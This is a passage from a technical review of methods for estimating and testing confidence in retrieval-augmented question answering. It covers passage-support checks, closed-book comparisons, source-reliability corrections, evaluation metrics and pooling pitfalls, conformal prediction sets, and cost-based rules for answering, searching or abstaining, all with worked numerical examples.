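The formula mainly checks whether the passage supports the final answer. It also requires a closed-book answer, but that changes the factor by at most 0.10. Like the five conditions, the formula assumes that the passage is true, so copying "Wembley" from a false passage gets a factor of 0.30, while correctly keeping the closed-book answer "Old Trafford" gets 1.15. Because the formula multiplies the original score by this factor, it can't raise a score of zero, such as the discrete semantic entropy of ten identical wrong answers.

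The best measure of support was MiniCheck, a model trained to check sentences against a text. For Llama 2 with passages from the Contriever search tool, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. Another measure, which compares the model's token probabilities with and without the passage, slightly lowered the AUROC on all three datasets.

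Soudani and colleagues attribute the improvement to meeting more of their five conditions, but that can't be the whole explanation. Semantic entropy should rise for stubborn errors, yet on Natural Questions the share for which it did went from 34% to 33% after the MiniCheck adjustment. The AUROC probably improved mostly because supported answers, which are usually correct, received much lower uncertainty scores.

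The choice of support measure matters a lot. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) uses the similarity between numerical representations (embeddings) of the answer and the passage, which takes little compute. This measure may barely distinguish "December 1972" from "December 1973", since both resemble a passage about the last moon landing. An entailment model is better suited to detecting that the years differ.

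### Treating supported and unsupported answers differently

An answer that doesn't follow from the passage may still be correct, because the model may have taken it from memory. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore estimate the chance of a correct answer separately for the two cases:

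P(correct) = P(supported) × P(correct | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(correct | unsupported)

Suppose a checking model estimates a 0.9 probability that the passage supports an answer. If similar answers are right 95% of the time when supported and 40% of the time when unsupported, the confidence score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 0.90. If the probability of support were only 0.1, the score would be about 0.46.

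For short answers, the researchers use semantic entropy as the estimate for supported answers and one of Lin and colleagues' measures of agreement among samples for unsupported ones. Neither measure is a probability, so they convert each to one with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls to answers already marked right or wrong. They fit separate curves for supported and unsupported answers. Fitting takes less than a second, and results on short answers levelled off at about 120 labelled examples. In a timing test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method added 1.7 seconds to the 2.2 seconds needed to answer.

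The gains on ordinary passages were small. Fadeeva and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a score flags wrong answers without flagging many correct ones. Their method scored 0.631 for the small Llama model, compared with 0.629 for the best ordinary uncertainty score. The largest gain among the four models was 0.029.

The test with false passages is more informative. GPT-4o rewrote half of the passages to include plausible errors, such as wrong dates or names. In this test, the most effective score for supported answers was the closed-book probability, which is the probability that the model gives the same answer without the passage. The method scored 0.813 when it used this probability for supported answers, compared with 0.780 for semantic entropy and 0.801 for the closed-book probability alone.

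The model's memory therefore helped to detect false passages. But when the altered passages were unrelated instead of false, closed-book probability was one of the weakest scores, at 0.502 compared with 0.666 for semantic entropy. A developer therefore needs to know roughly which kind of bad passage to expect before choosing a score.

### Predicting whether a passage will help

A system can also estimate, before the model answers, how likely the answer is to be correct. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) train a small network to predict how useful a passage will be to a particular model.

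To create the training data, the model answers each question five times, each time with a different one of the top five search results. A larger model grades the answer as correct (a = 1) or wrong (a = 0), and an entailment model scores from 0 to 1 how well the passage supports it (e). The passage's utility is the average:

utility = (a + e) / 2

A correct answer that the passage fully supports has a utility of 1. A correct answer from memory and a wrong answer copied from a false passage both have a utility of about 0.5. To distinguish these two cases, the network is trained jointly to score the more useful of two passages higher by a set margin and to predict whether the model's answer will be correct.

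When the system is running, the network scores each passage and the highest score becomes the confidence. For a question about who sings a duet with Reba McEntire, the passage that named Linda Davis scored 4.1 and two passages about other duets scored about −3.9, so the confidence was 4.1. These are the AUROCs for Gemma 2 9B:

| Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | SQuAD | PopQA | RefuNQ |
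|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Passage utility | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Passage utility's advantage was largest on RefuNQ, which includes questions about things that don't exist. Models tend to answer these confidently and then rate their own answers as correct. But for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, passage utility scored lower than P(True), at 0.78 versus 0.88.

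Training on the model's own successes and failures improved the confidence score. When the ranking task used only the entailment score, the average AUROC fell by 0.08 for each of the three models tested. Evidently, a passage can support an answer even if a given model cannot use it well.

This method roughly measures whether a passage is sufficient for one particular model to answer the question, and it may pick up some signs of false passages from the graded answers. But the score depends only on the question and the passage, so it would stay at 4.1 even if the model read the passage about Linda Davis and still answered "Trisha Yearwood". Taking the highest score also hides a misleading passage when a good one is present. And if a question needs facts from two passages, both may look unhelpful on their own, as Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata acknowledge.

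Running the network takes little compute, but each answering model and each question set needs its own network, trained on graded answers. The published results therefore give little evidence of how well a trained network would do on unfamiliar questions.

In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) instead filter passages by their search scores, using conformal prediction. They collect the search scores of passages known to be correct and set a threshold that 90% of those passages meet. If new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold, a correct passage should pass about 90% of the time.

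The guarantee is that the filter accepts 90% of the correct passages, which doesn't mean that 90% of the passages it accepts are correct. The paper's formula incorrectly equates the two percentages. Suppose a search returns 100 correct passages and 400 wrong ones, and the filter accepts 90 of the correct ones and 60 of the wrong ones. The filter meets the guarantee, but only 60% of the accepted passages are correct.

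Even the real guarantee fails when the search tool often misses the right passage. In two sets of financial questions, at least one passage passed the filter for only 61% and 76% of the questions, respectively. Filtering lowered the share of answers accepted by an automated grader from 65% to 50% on one set and from 60% to 50% on the other. On a set of expert-written questions, where the search worked better, filtering raised the share from 53% to about 60%.

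### Scores from hidden states

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, start from a comparison with an ideal model. Let P*(y) be the probability that the ideal model gives to the next token y, and P(y) the probability from the actual model. Their total uncertainty is the cross-entropy of the two, which splits into two parts:

−Σ P*(y) ln P(y) = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P)

H(P*) is the entropy that even the ideal model would have, for example because the question is ambiguous. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of the total due to the actual model's shortcomings. If the ideal model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the actual model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 0.551 nats, of which 0.325 is unavoidable and 0.226 is due to the model.

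Nobody has the ideal model, so Bakman and colleagues approximate it by the same model with a perfect prompt. The two then share all their weights and differ only in their hidden states, h* and h. The researchers prove that

KL(P* ‖ P) ≤ 2 ‖W‖ × ‖h* − h‖

where W is the fixed table of weights that turns the last hidden state into token scores. A small distance between the hidden states therefore guarantees a small shortfall. Finding the perfect prompt is impractical, so they guess that three features account for most of the distance: relying on the passage, understanding it, and honesty.

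The method finds a direction for each feature by running the model twice on each labelled example. For reliance, one prompt includes an instruction to look at the context and the other an instruction to use the model's own knowledge. For understanding, the two passages are identical except that one includes the correct answer. For honesty, one prompt includes an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to be a liar. The method subtracts one hidden state from the other and takes the main direction of the differences across all examples. It uses the layer where each direction best predicts correct answers, and fits a weight for each of the three.

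Scoring a new answer requires only three dot products, with no extra samples. The table compares the AUROC of semantic entropy, based on five samples, with that of feature gaps:

| Model | Qasper (research papers) | HotpotQA | NarrativeQA (stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.672 → 0.753 | 0.690 → 0.780 | 0.723 → 0.740 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.696 → 0.759 | 0.689 → 0.714 | 0.751 → 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.671 → 0.733 | 0.651 → 0.761 | 0.695 → 0.707 |

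Feature gaps did better in every comparison but one of the nine, Mistral on NarrativeQA. Bakman and colleagues attribute this exception to the length of the stories, since 13% of the examples exceeded the model's limit of 32,000 tokens. But semantic entropy still worked on the same stories, so hidden-state features may be more fragile on very long texts.

These results used 256 labelled examples. The researchers say the method still clearly beats the alternatives with 64, but their figures don't support this. They measure performance with the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 100 for a perfect ranking of answers and 0 for a random one. With 64 examples, the method's ratio on Qasper fell from about 60 to about 40 for Mistral and Qwen, lower than that of several confidence scores that need no labels.

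The mathematics gives a reason to use hidden states, but the method doesn't measure the distance to an ideally prompted model. The score is a weighted sum of three features, fitted to past answers. It mainly measures how well the passage supports the answer, since two of the features concern how the model uses the passage. An answer drawn accurately from a false passage could therefore receive a good score.

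Commercial models' hidden states are usually unavailable, so Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, have a second, open model read the passage, the question and the answer. Their probe is a logistic regression on this observer model's hidden states, averaged over the answer's tokens at a middle layer. It needs one pass and no generated text. Asking the observer whether the passage supported the answer gave an AUROC at least 0.166 lower than the probe's in each of the four models tested. The probe checks whether the passage supports the answer but doesn't assess whether the passage is true.

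An observer can't estimate the original model's uncertainty well from a stand-in model's scores. For this reason, *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting answers that don't match their source, leaves uncertainty scores out of one comparison. In a test where the same model supplied both the answers and the scores, the three best uncertainty scores had AUROCs between 0.588 and 0.674, and combining the best ones reached only 0.690. Adding more scores of the same kind seems to help less than adding a different kind of check.

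### Comparing the answers with and without the passage

The simplest memory check, which Setiawan tested, compares the model's closed-book answer with its answer from the passage. Agreement supports the answer because the model's training and the passage are at least partly separate sources. Disagreement is harder to interpret because the passage may have misled the model or corrected it.

Suppose a model's memory is right on 60% of questions and it always gives the passage's answer when it has one. Suppose also that errors in the two sources are independent, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer a fifth of the time. For 1,000 questions, the results depend heavily on how many passages are true:

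| Invented example | 90% of passages true | 50% of passages true |
|---|---|---|
| Answers agree, both right | 540 | 300 |
| Answers agree, both wrong | 8 | 40 |
| Answers differ, passage right | 360 | 200 |
| Answers differ, memory right | 60 | 300 |
| Answers differ, neither right | 32 | 160 |

If 90% of the passages are true, an answer that both sources share is right about 99% of the time. When the sources disagree, the passage's answer is still right 80% of the time, so a system that abstained on every disagreement would discard 360 correct answers to avoid 92 wrong ones. If only half of the passages are true, the passage's answer is right in 30% of disagreements, and abstaining makes much more sense.

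Real errors are not fully independent. The model may have learned the same misconception that appears in the passage, or even been trained on the passage itself, which makes agreement weaker evidence that the answer is correct. The two answers can also agree because the model ignored the passage, so it is still worth checking whether the passage supports the answer.

A larger disagreement between the passage and the model's memory doesn't show which is right. Pham and Tran measured how far a wrong passage shifted Llama's token probabilities, on a scale where zero means no shift. The average was 0.375 for questions that Llama could answer correctly from memory and 0.367 for those it couldn't. The existing method AdaCAD gives the passage more influence when the shift is larger. When the passage was wrong but Llama could answer correctly from memory, AdaCAD produced a wrong answer 70% of the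 time, compared with 20% for an ordinary prompt.

The closed-book answer has to come from a separate prompt. When Pham and Tran let the models use their own knowledge while reading a wrong passage, the models correctly answered only 8% and 12% of the questions they could answer without a passage. Having the models first write down what they knew raised these shares to 67% for Qwen and 32% for Llama.

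Comparing only the two final answers also ignores the probabilities the model gave to other answers. A model that answers "Wembley" closed-book may give "Old Trafford" a probability of 0.35 or of 0.0001. If the passage then names Old Trafford, the disagreement is much less worrying at 0.35. The closed-book probability that Fadeeva and colleagues use captures this difference.

The memory check can only be as reliable as the model's memory. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), models without a passage correctly answered 73% to 93% of the questions in one benchmark, but only 39% to 61% in another. For questions about a company's internal documents, the figure may be close to zero.

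### Adding the reliability of the source

Since the meaning of a disagreement depends on how often the passages are right, Pham and Tran make that share an explicit input, π. They first train a classifier to give each candidate answer a probability of being correct, using data in which a known share of passages, π₀, are right. In a new setting, they shift the log-odds of every answer that comes from the passage:

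new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π / (1 − π)) − ln(π₀ / (1 − π₀))

The same shift gives a rough correction to the score of 0.89 for the Wembley answer. If the regression was trained on a collection in which 90% of passages were true and is now used on one where only 60% are, the new log-odds are 2.1 + 0.41 − 2.20, or 0.31, and the score falls to 0.58. The correction is the same whether the passage is true or false, because it is based on the collection as a whole.

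A system's operator can estimate π by checking a sample of passages that contain an answer. If the answer is right in 88 of 100 passages, π is probably between 80% and 93%. Separate estimates for different sources, such as official pages and forum posts, would be more useful than one overall figure.

Pham and Tran show why no fixed rule can replace an estimate of π, the probability that the passage is right. If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer loses one, always following the passage scores 2π − 1 on average, while always following a memory that is right 60% of the time scores 0.2. Following the passage is therefore better only when π is above 0.6. A system that knows π can choose the better rule, or combine both sources and do better than either.

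Their full system collects the model's knowledge in one greedy run and five sampled runs, counts how often each fact recurs, and answers only if the best candidate's probability exceeds one half. On their own benchmark, where a quarter of the passages were fully correct, the version built on Qwen scored 45.3 points per hundred questions, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative. It took about five seconds per question.

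The method worked less well on unfamiliar material. On passages from another benchmark, the Llama version assigned an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right only 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, which the models got wrong 60% of the time without a passage, the Qwen version scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt. The log-odds formula is exact only if the original probabilities are well calibrated and only the share of correct passages has changed, and neither condition held here.

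### Choosing by access and by trust

Each method leaves at least one check incomplete:

| Method | Sufficiency | Truth | Support | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues | Yes | No | Only through self-rating | Only through self-rating |
| Soudani and colleagues | No | Assumed | Yes | Very small weight |
| Fadeeva and colleagues | No | Only through memory | Yes | Yes |
| Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata | Yes, for one model | Partly, from graded answers | No | Partly, from graded answers |
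| Bakman and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Pham and Tran | Partly | Average for the collection | Yes | Yes |

A developer with text-only access can use agreement among samples in place of token probabilities, and can use separate models to label whether the passage is sufficient and check whether it supports the answer. Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, tested a confidence score that combined the model's certainty, the agreement between answer and evidence, and the spread of the search scores. Only certainty predicted correctness well. The agreement measure was unsuitable for short answers, and the spread of the search scores at first pointed in the wrong direction. Each signal therefore needs testing on its own before it goes into a combined score.

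With token probabilities, the memory check takes less compute and is more precise, because one extra pass gives the closed-book probability of the passage's answer. But according to *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, a length-normalised likelihood isn't an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, so a regression or an isotonic curve has to convert it into one. With hidden states and about 250 labelled answers, feature gaps remove the need for repeated samples.

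How far the source can be trusted then determines which checks deserve the effort:

| Access | Trusted source | Source of mixed quality |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Agreement among samples, a sufficiency label and a support check | Add a separate closed-book answer and an estimate of π |
| Token probabilities | Semantic entropy, a sufficiency label and a support check | Add the closed-book probability of the answer and an estimate of π |
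| Hidden states | Feature gaps and a sufficiency label | Add the closed-book probability of the answer and an estimate of π |

For a carefully maintained manual, a closed-book comparison may do more harm than good, since in most disagreements the manual will be right and the model wrong. For open web search, the comparison is worth making on subjects that the model knows well. If the source is doubtful and the model knows little about the subject, the system needs a second, independent source.

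## Testing the score and deciding when to answer, look something up or abstain

Testing a confidence score takes several measures, calculated separately for each kind of passage. One measure isn't enough because a score can rank answers well but misstate how likely each one is to be correct, or match the model's accuracy on average but be useless for ranking.

### Three ways to measure a score

Suppose a model answers five questions:

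| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Squared gap | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The Brier score averages the squared gaps between confidence and correctness, which gives 0.79 / 5, or 0.158.

AUROC is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. The five answers make six such pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

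Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. If it gives only its two most confident answers out of five, its coverage is 40% and its accuracy is 100%. At 80% coverage its accuracy is 75%, and at full coverage it is 60%.

Halving all five confidences would raise the Brier score to 0.26, but it would leave the AUROC and the accuracy at each coverage unchanged because the order stays the same. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) rescaled a model's confidences in real answers by fitting a logistic curve to Qwen3-14B's P(True) scores on 500 trivia questions. On new trivia questions, the curve improved the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189, while the AUROC stayed at 0.779.

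Accuracy at a given coverage is the closest of the three measures to what a user notices. When Kamthan tested AB-RAG with Claude Haiku on 200 trivia questions, 40% of the answers were correct. Among the 139 answers with a confidence of at least 0.6 (about 70% coverage), 57.6% were correct. But a model that answers more questions correctly will be more accurate at every coverage, even if its confidence score is useless. Scores should therefore be compared on the same answers, as Joren and colleagues did with their combined score and self-rated confidence.

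The Brier score also depends heavily on accuracy. If 98% of answers are right and every answer gets a confidence of 0.98, the score is

0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98² = 0.0196

If a model answers 98% of questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.98, its Brier score is 0.0196. That looks excellent, but the AUROC is 0.5, because identical confidences can't rank correct answers above wrong ones. In general, giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy, a, produces a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.172 at 78% accuracy and 0.192 at 26%. A useful confidence score has to produce a lower Brier score than this. If false passages cut accuracy to 5% while the confidence stayed at 0.98, the Brier score would be 0.91.

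### How pooling the conditions misleads

Take 100 closed-book answers with 26% accuracy and 100 passage-based answers with 78%, the percentages that Kossen and colleagues found for a small Llama 2 model. Suppose the score is 1 for an answer from a passage and 0 for a closed-book answer. Within each group every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the groups changes the result:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Credit per pair |
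|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Closed-book | 26 × 74 = 1,924 | 0.5 |
| With passage | With passage | 78 × 22 = 1,716 | 0.5 |
| With passage | Closed-book | 78 × 74 = 5,772 | 1 |
| Closed-book | With passage | 26 × 22 = 572 | 0 |
| All pairs | | 9,984 | 0.76 on average |

The pooled AUROC is 0.76, even though the score only shows which group an answer belongs to. Answering only the top-scoring half of the questions (50% coverage) likewise raises accuracy from 52% to 78% just because it drops every closed-book answer.

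*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the general formula, in which λ is the share of pairs that come from the same group:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

In the example, λ is 0.365 and the AUROC between groups is 0.910, which again gives a pooled AUROC of 0.76. With many groups, λ can become so small that the pooled figure barely reflects performance within them. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) groups attempts by question. One certainty measure had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but only 0.583 for right and wrong attempts at the same question. The lower figure had little effect on the pooled one because 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

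Pooling can also make a good score look bad. Suppose half the answers are right in each condition, and score A ranks them perfectly within each condition but always gives passage-based answers higher values. Its AUROC is 1 in each condition but 0.75 when pooled. If score B has an AUROC of 0.8 both in each condition and when pooled, it has the higher pooled AUROC even though A is better in each condition. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) links such reversals to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

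*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) found these reversals in an analysis of 11,019 published answers from one language model. It compared all 595 pairs of 35 uncertainty scores. In 66 comparisons on held-out data, one score did better than the other within each of the four tasks but did worse under some mix of them. Adjusting each score to have the same distribution in every task removed all 66 reversals.

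Pooled AUROC is useful if a system applies one cut-off to both closed-book and passage-based answers, but the result holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. A researcher should report all three measures separately for no passage, a true and sufficient passage, an incomplete one, an unrelated one and a false one. Each condition needs plenty of right and wrong answers, because with 78 right and 22 wrong, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.1.

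### Why a closed-book threshold may not carry over

Adding a passage changes both how often the model is right and how its confidence values are spread. Here is an invented example that uses agreement among ten samples as the score, with the same overall accuracies of 26% and 78%:

| Agreement | Right, closed-book | Right, with passage |
|---|---|---|
| All ten samples | 18 of 20 (90%) | 67 of 84 (80%) |
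| Seven to nine | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Six or fewer | 2 of 60 (3%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

A developer who wants 85% accuracy might decide from the closed-book results to accept only unanimous answers. With passages, unanimous answers are right 80% of the time, so the system would miss its target. If the target were 75%, the same rule would needlessly discard the ten passage-based answers in the second row.

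Recalibration converts a raw score into an estimated probability that the answer is correct. The developer grades the model's answers to held-out questions in every condition and fits a separate curve for each condition. Terven and colleagues use a logistic regression with the raw score as its only input. Isotonic regression can fit more complicated shapes but usually needs more data. All versions of a question, and all questions that share a passage, belong in the same set, either fitting or testing, because otherwise the test isn't independent.

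The developer should choose the cut-off before looking at the test questions. In its main analysis, *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) chooses the cut-off with the lowest cost on calibration data, then evaluates it once on separate test data.

A system can apply a separate curve for a condition only if it can recognise that condition. It can always detect whether the prompt contains a passage, and a sufficiency label can identify some incomplete passages, but the system usually can't tell which passages are false. The passage curve therefore has to come from a realistic mix of passages, including false ones. If a tenth of the passages were false, and unanimous answers from them were right only 5% of the time, the 80% in the table would fall to about 72%.

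Recalibration can greatly reduce a score's calibration error, but a low error doesn't prove that the score can rank right answers above wrong ones. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked Qwen3-8B how confident it was that it could answer questions about obscure facts. Isotonic regression reduced the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. However, the model answered 22.6% of the test questions correctly without retrieval, so assigning every question a confidence of 0.226 would have produced no calibration error while giving no way to rank the answers.

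A fitted curve can also fail on new questions, even if the prompt format stays the same. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to judge Qwen's closed-book answers, calibrated it on trivia questions and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, but only 54% of the answers it gave a probability above 0.65 were right. At the penalties tested, the system scored slightly worse on average than if it had always abstained. Some of the apparent errors were grading mistakes, and correcting those found in a reviewed sample brought the result close to break-even.

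### Prediction sets

A system can also express uncertainty by returning a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction, which Geissler and colleagues used to filter passages, can build this set so that it contains the correct answer at least a fixed share of the time. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to test RAG systems on multiple-choice questions, with a target of including the correct answer at least 90% of the time.

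Suppose the software has 99 calibration questions with known answers. For each one, it calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct option. It sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest as the limit. If the limit is 0.85, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 would give a set of two, and a passage that raised the top option's probability to 0.95 would shrink the set to one. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues average the set sizes from this method and a related one that adds up probabilities starting with the most likely option.

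The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Random draws from the same source meet this condition. Calibrating on closed-book prompts and then adding passages breaks it, and so does a rise in the share of false passages. A false passage might lead the model to assign a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option, and the prediction set would then contain only that option.

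Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all questions, so it may not hold for the sets with a single option. Similarly, a developer can use conformal methods to limit wrong answers to 5% of all questions, but if the system answers only 10% of the questions, half of its answers could be wrong.

URAG has separate calibration and test questions for each dataset. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, without retrieval and with a simple RAG system:

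| Questions about | Accuracy | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to computer code | 21% → 76% | 4.64 → 2.46 |
| Scientific claims | 45% → 70% | 2.59 → 1.94 |
| Health claims | 45% → 54% | 2.62 → 2.65 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 34% → 40% | 3.48 → 3.54 |

Retrieval raised accuracy on all four, but the sets became clearly smaller only on the two with large gains. For an older system called FiD, the sets for health claims always contained all three options, so they met the guarantee of including the correct answer but ruled nothing out.

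URAG reports a correlation of −0.76 between accuracy and set size. Each data point is the average for one RAG method, so the result means that more accurate methods tended to have smaller sets. It doesn't show that, within one method, answers with smaller sets are more likely to be right. Suppose one method is right 70% of the time and always returns two options, and another is right 50% of the time and always returns three. The correlation across the two methods is −1, but set size can't help identify either method's errors because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

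The correlation also depends heavily on FiD, which has by far the lowest accuracy and uses a weaker language model than the others. Without FiD, the correlation recalculated from the published averages is about −0.33.

### When to answer, look up or abstain

A system with a calibrated probability can decide when to answer by the same rule as for guessing on a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −c and abstaining scores 0, an answer that is right with probability p scores p − c(1 − p) on average. The system should therefore answer only when p exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 0.8 for c = 4. The penalties in the IT ticket study give the same threshold. They are 0 for sending a ticket to the right team, 1 for asking a person to sort it and 5 for sending it to the wrong team. Compared with asking a person, a correct decision gains 1 and a wrong one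 loses 4, so c is again 4.

Looking something up adds a third option. Suppose a search costs ℓ and finds a sufficient passage with probability s, the model then answers correctly with probability r, and the system abstains if the search fails. If r is high enough to justify answering, the search is worth

V = s × [r − c(1 − r)] − ℓ

With c = 4, s = 0.8, r = 0.95 and ℓ = 0.1, V = 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.5. The closed-book answer has to beat V, so the system should answer from memory only when p is above (c + V)/(1 + c) = 0.9. This threshold is higher than it would be without a good search tool.

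| Chance that memory is right | Search succeeds | Answer from memory | Look up | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | Answer |
| 0.85 | 80% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | Look up |
| 0.30 | 80% | −2.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Look up |
| 0.30 | 10% | −2.50 | −0.025 | 0 | Abstain |

False passages lower r. If only 80% of the sufficient passages are true and a false one always leads to a wrong answer, r falls from 0.95 to 0.76. That is below the threshold of 0.8, so the system should abstain even after finding a passage. At this penalty, answering from the source is worthwhile only if at least 84% of its sufficient passages are true.

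Some published rules leave out the penalty for a wrong answer. *Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching when the chance of finding a good passage, multiplied by the chance of answering correctly from it, exceeds the chance that memory is right. With the same numbers, the product is 0.76, so a model with p = 0.85 would answer from memory. But with c = 4, searching is worth twice as much as answering from memory, because a system that can abstain loses only the search cost when the search fails.

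### Models don't apply the rule reliably themselves

Stating the penalty in the prompt and letting the model decide did not work in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. The models almost never abstained, even at penalties where abstaining on most questions would have been the best policy. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence made hardly any difference.

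The researchers then applied the c/(1 + c) rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. This improved all ten models' results on very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5 mini's average score, divided by 1 + c to make the penalties comparable, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Still, every model would have done better by always abstaining. The models' calibration errors on these questions were between 0.47 and 0.85, which is too large for the rule to work properly.

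These results also limit how useful a stated penalty is for diagnosing a wrong answer. A model that repeats "James Grant" when the prompt states a nine-point penalty for errors may have high confidence in the answer, or the penalty may not affect its response.

### Using uncertainty to trigger a search

A system can skip the search when the model seems certain. Chen and colleagues have the model answer from memory first and search only if the length-normalised uncertainty of that answer exceeds a cut-off. They tested Qwen2.5 models on five question sets. The 72-billion-parameter model averaged 31.9% exactly correct answers without retrieval and 38.8% with ordinary retrieval on every question. With their system, the model averaged 40.5% and searched on only 75% of the questions.

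The system also uses a different search method, which combines results for the question with results for a text the model writes, so the gain can't all be credited to the trigger. The cut-off of 0.005 was also very strict, as the model skipped the search only if its tokens had a typical probability of at least 99.5%. The same cut-off can have quite different effects on different sets of questions. At 0.01, the large model searched on 54% of TriviaQA questions and 82% of those in SQuAD.

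Asking a model whether it needs to search can fail badly. When Chen and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, its replies called for a search on 0.1% of questions, although it could answer only 23% of all the questions correctly from memory.

Ding and colleagues included the cost of searching. In their experiment on 1,000 questions, a correct answer was worth 1 without a search and between 0.1 and 0.65 after one, and wrong answers cost nothing. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

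| Policy | Questions searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides, given its calibrated confidence | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Always searching gave the best accuracy in the table but the lowest reward. Searching on a random 65% of questions would have given a reward of about 0.218, so choosing when to search clearly helped. However, most of that benefit was there before the model received its calibrated confidence, which raised the reward by only 0.01, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

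Uncertainty can also determine how much text to fetch. Kamthan's AB-RAG starts with five passages and adds five more when confidence is below 0.6, for up to three rounds. Compared with fetching a fixed amount of text, this raised exact-match accuracy from 39.5% to 45.0% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and from 35.5% to 40.0% for Claude Haiku on trivia questions. It made no difference for the smallest model and almost none for Claude on questions that combine several facts. With about 200 questions per test, even the larger gains are uncertain, and some of the benefit may come simply from supplying more text.

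Zhou and colleagues criticise systems that rely on one fixed uncertainty cut-off, because adding passages changes the model's calibration. Their method uses the model's closed-book uncertainty, and how much the passages change it, to choose between answering from memory, answering from the passages and abstaining. They tested it with ten irrelevant passages per question. Compared with a single cut-off, it raised the share of correct answers and justified refusals from 43.7% to 52.3%, and it cut refusals of questions the model could have answered from 77% to 28%. Because all the passages were irrelevant, the test doesn't show how well the method would work when some searches succeed.

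The main weakness of all these triggers is that they miss consistent errors, because the model's uncertainty is low and the system never looks the answer up. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) uses statistics from the model's training text instead of the model's own signals. It searches when the question mentions something that rarely appeared in training, or when an answer links two names that never appeared together. This could catch some confident fabrications, but it requires access to the training text, which most developers don't publish. It also wouldn't catch a misconception that the training text repeats often.

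High uncertainty doesn't always justify a search. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, argue that the important question is whether intervening would change the outcome, not how likely the system is to fail. A search won't help if the user's question is ambiguous or no source has the answer. In an experiment in the same survey, with systems that take up to 50 steps, averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late. Reports on systems that search repeatedly should therefore also separate results by the number of searches so far.
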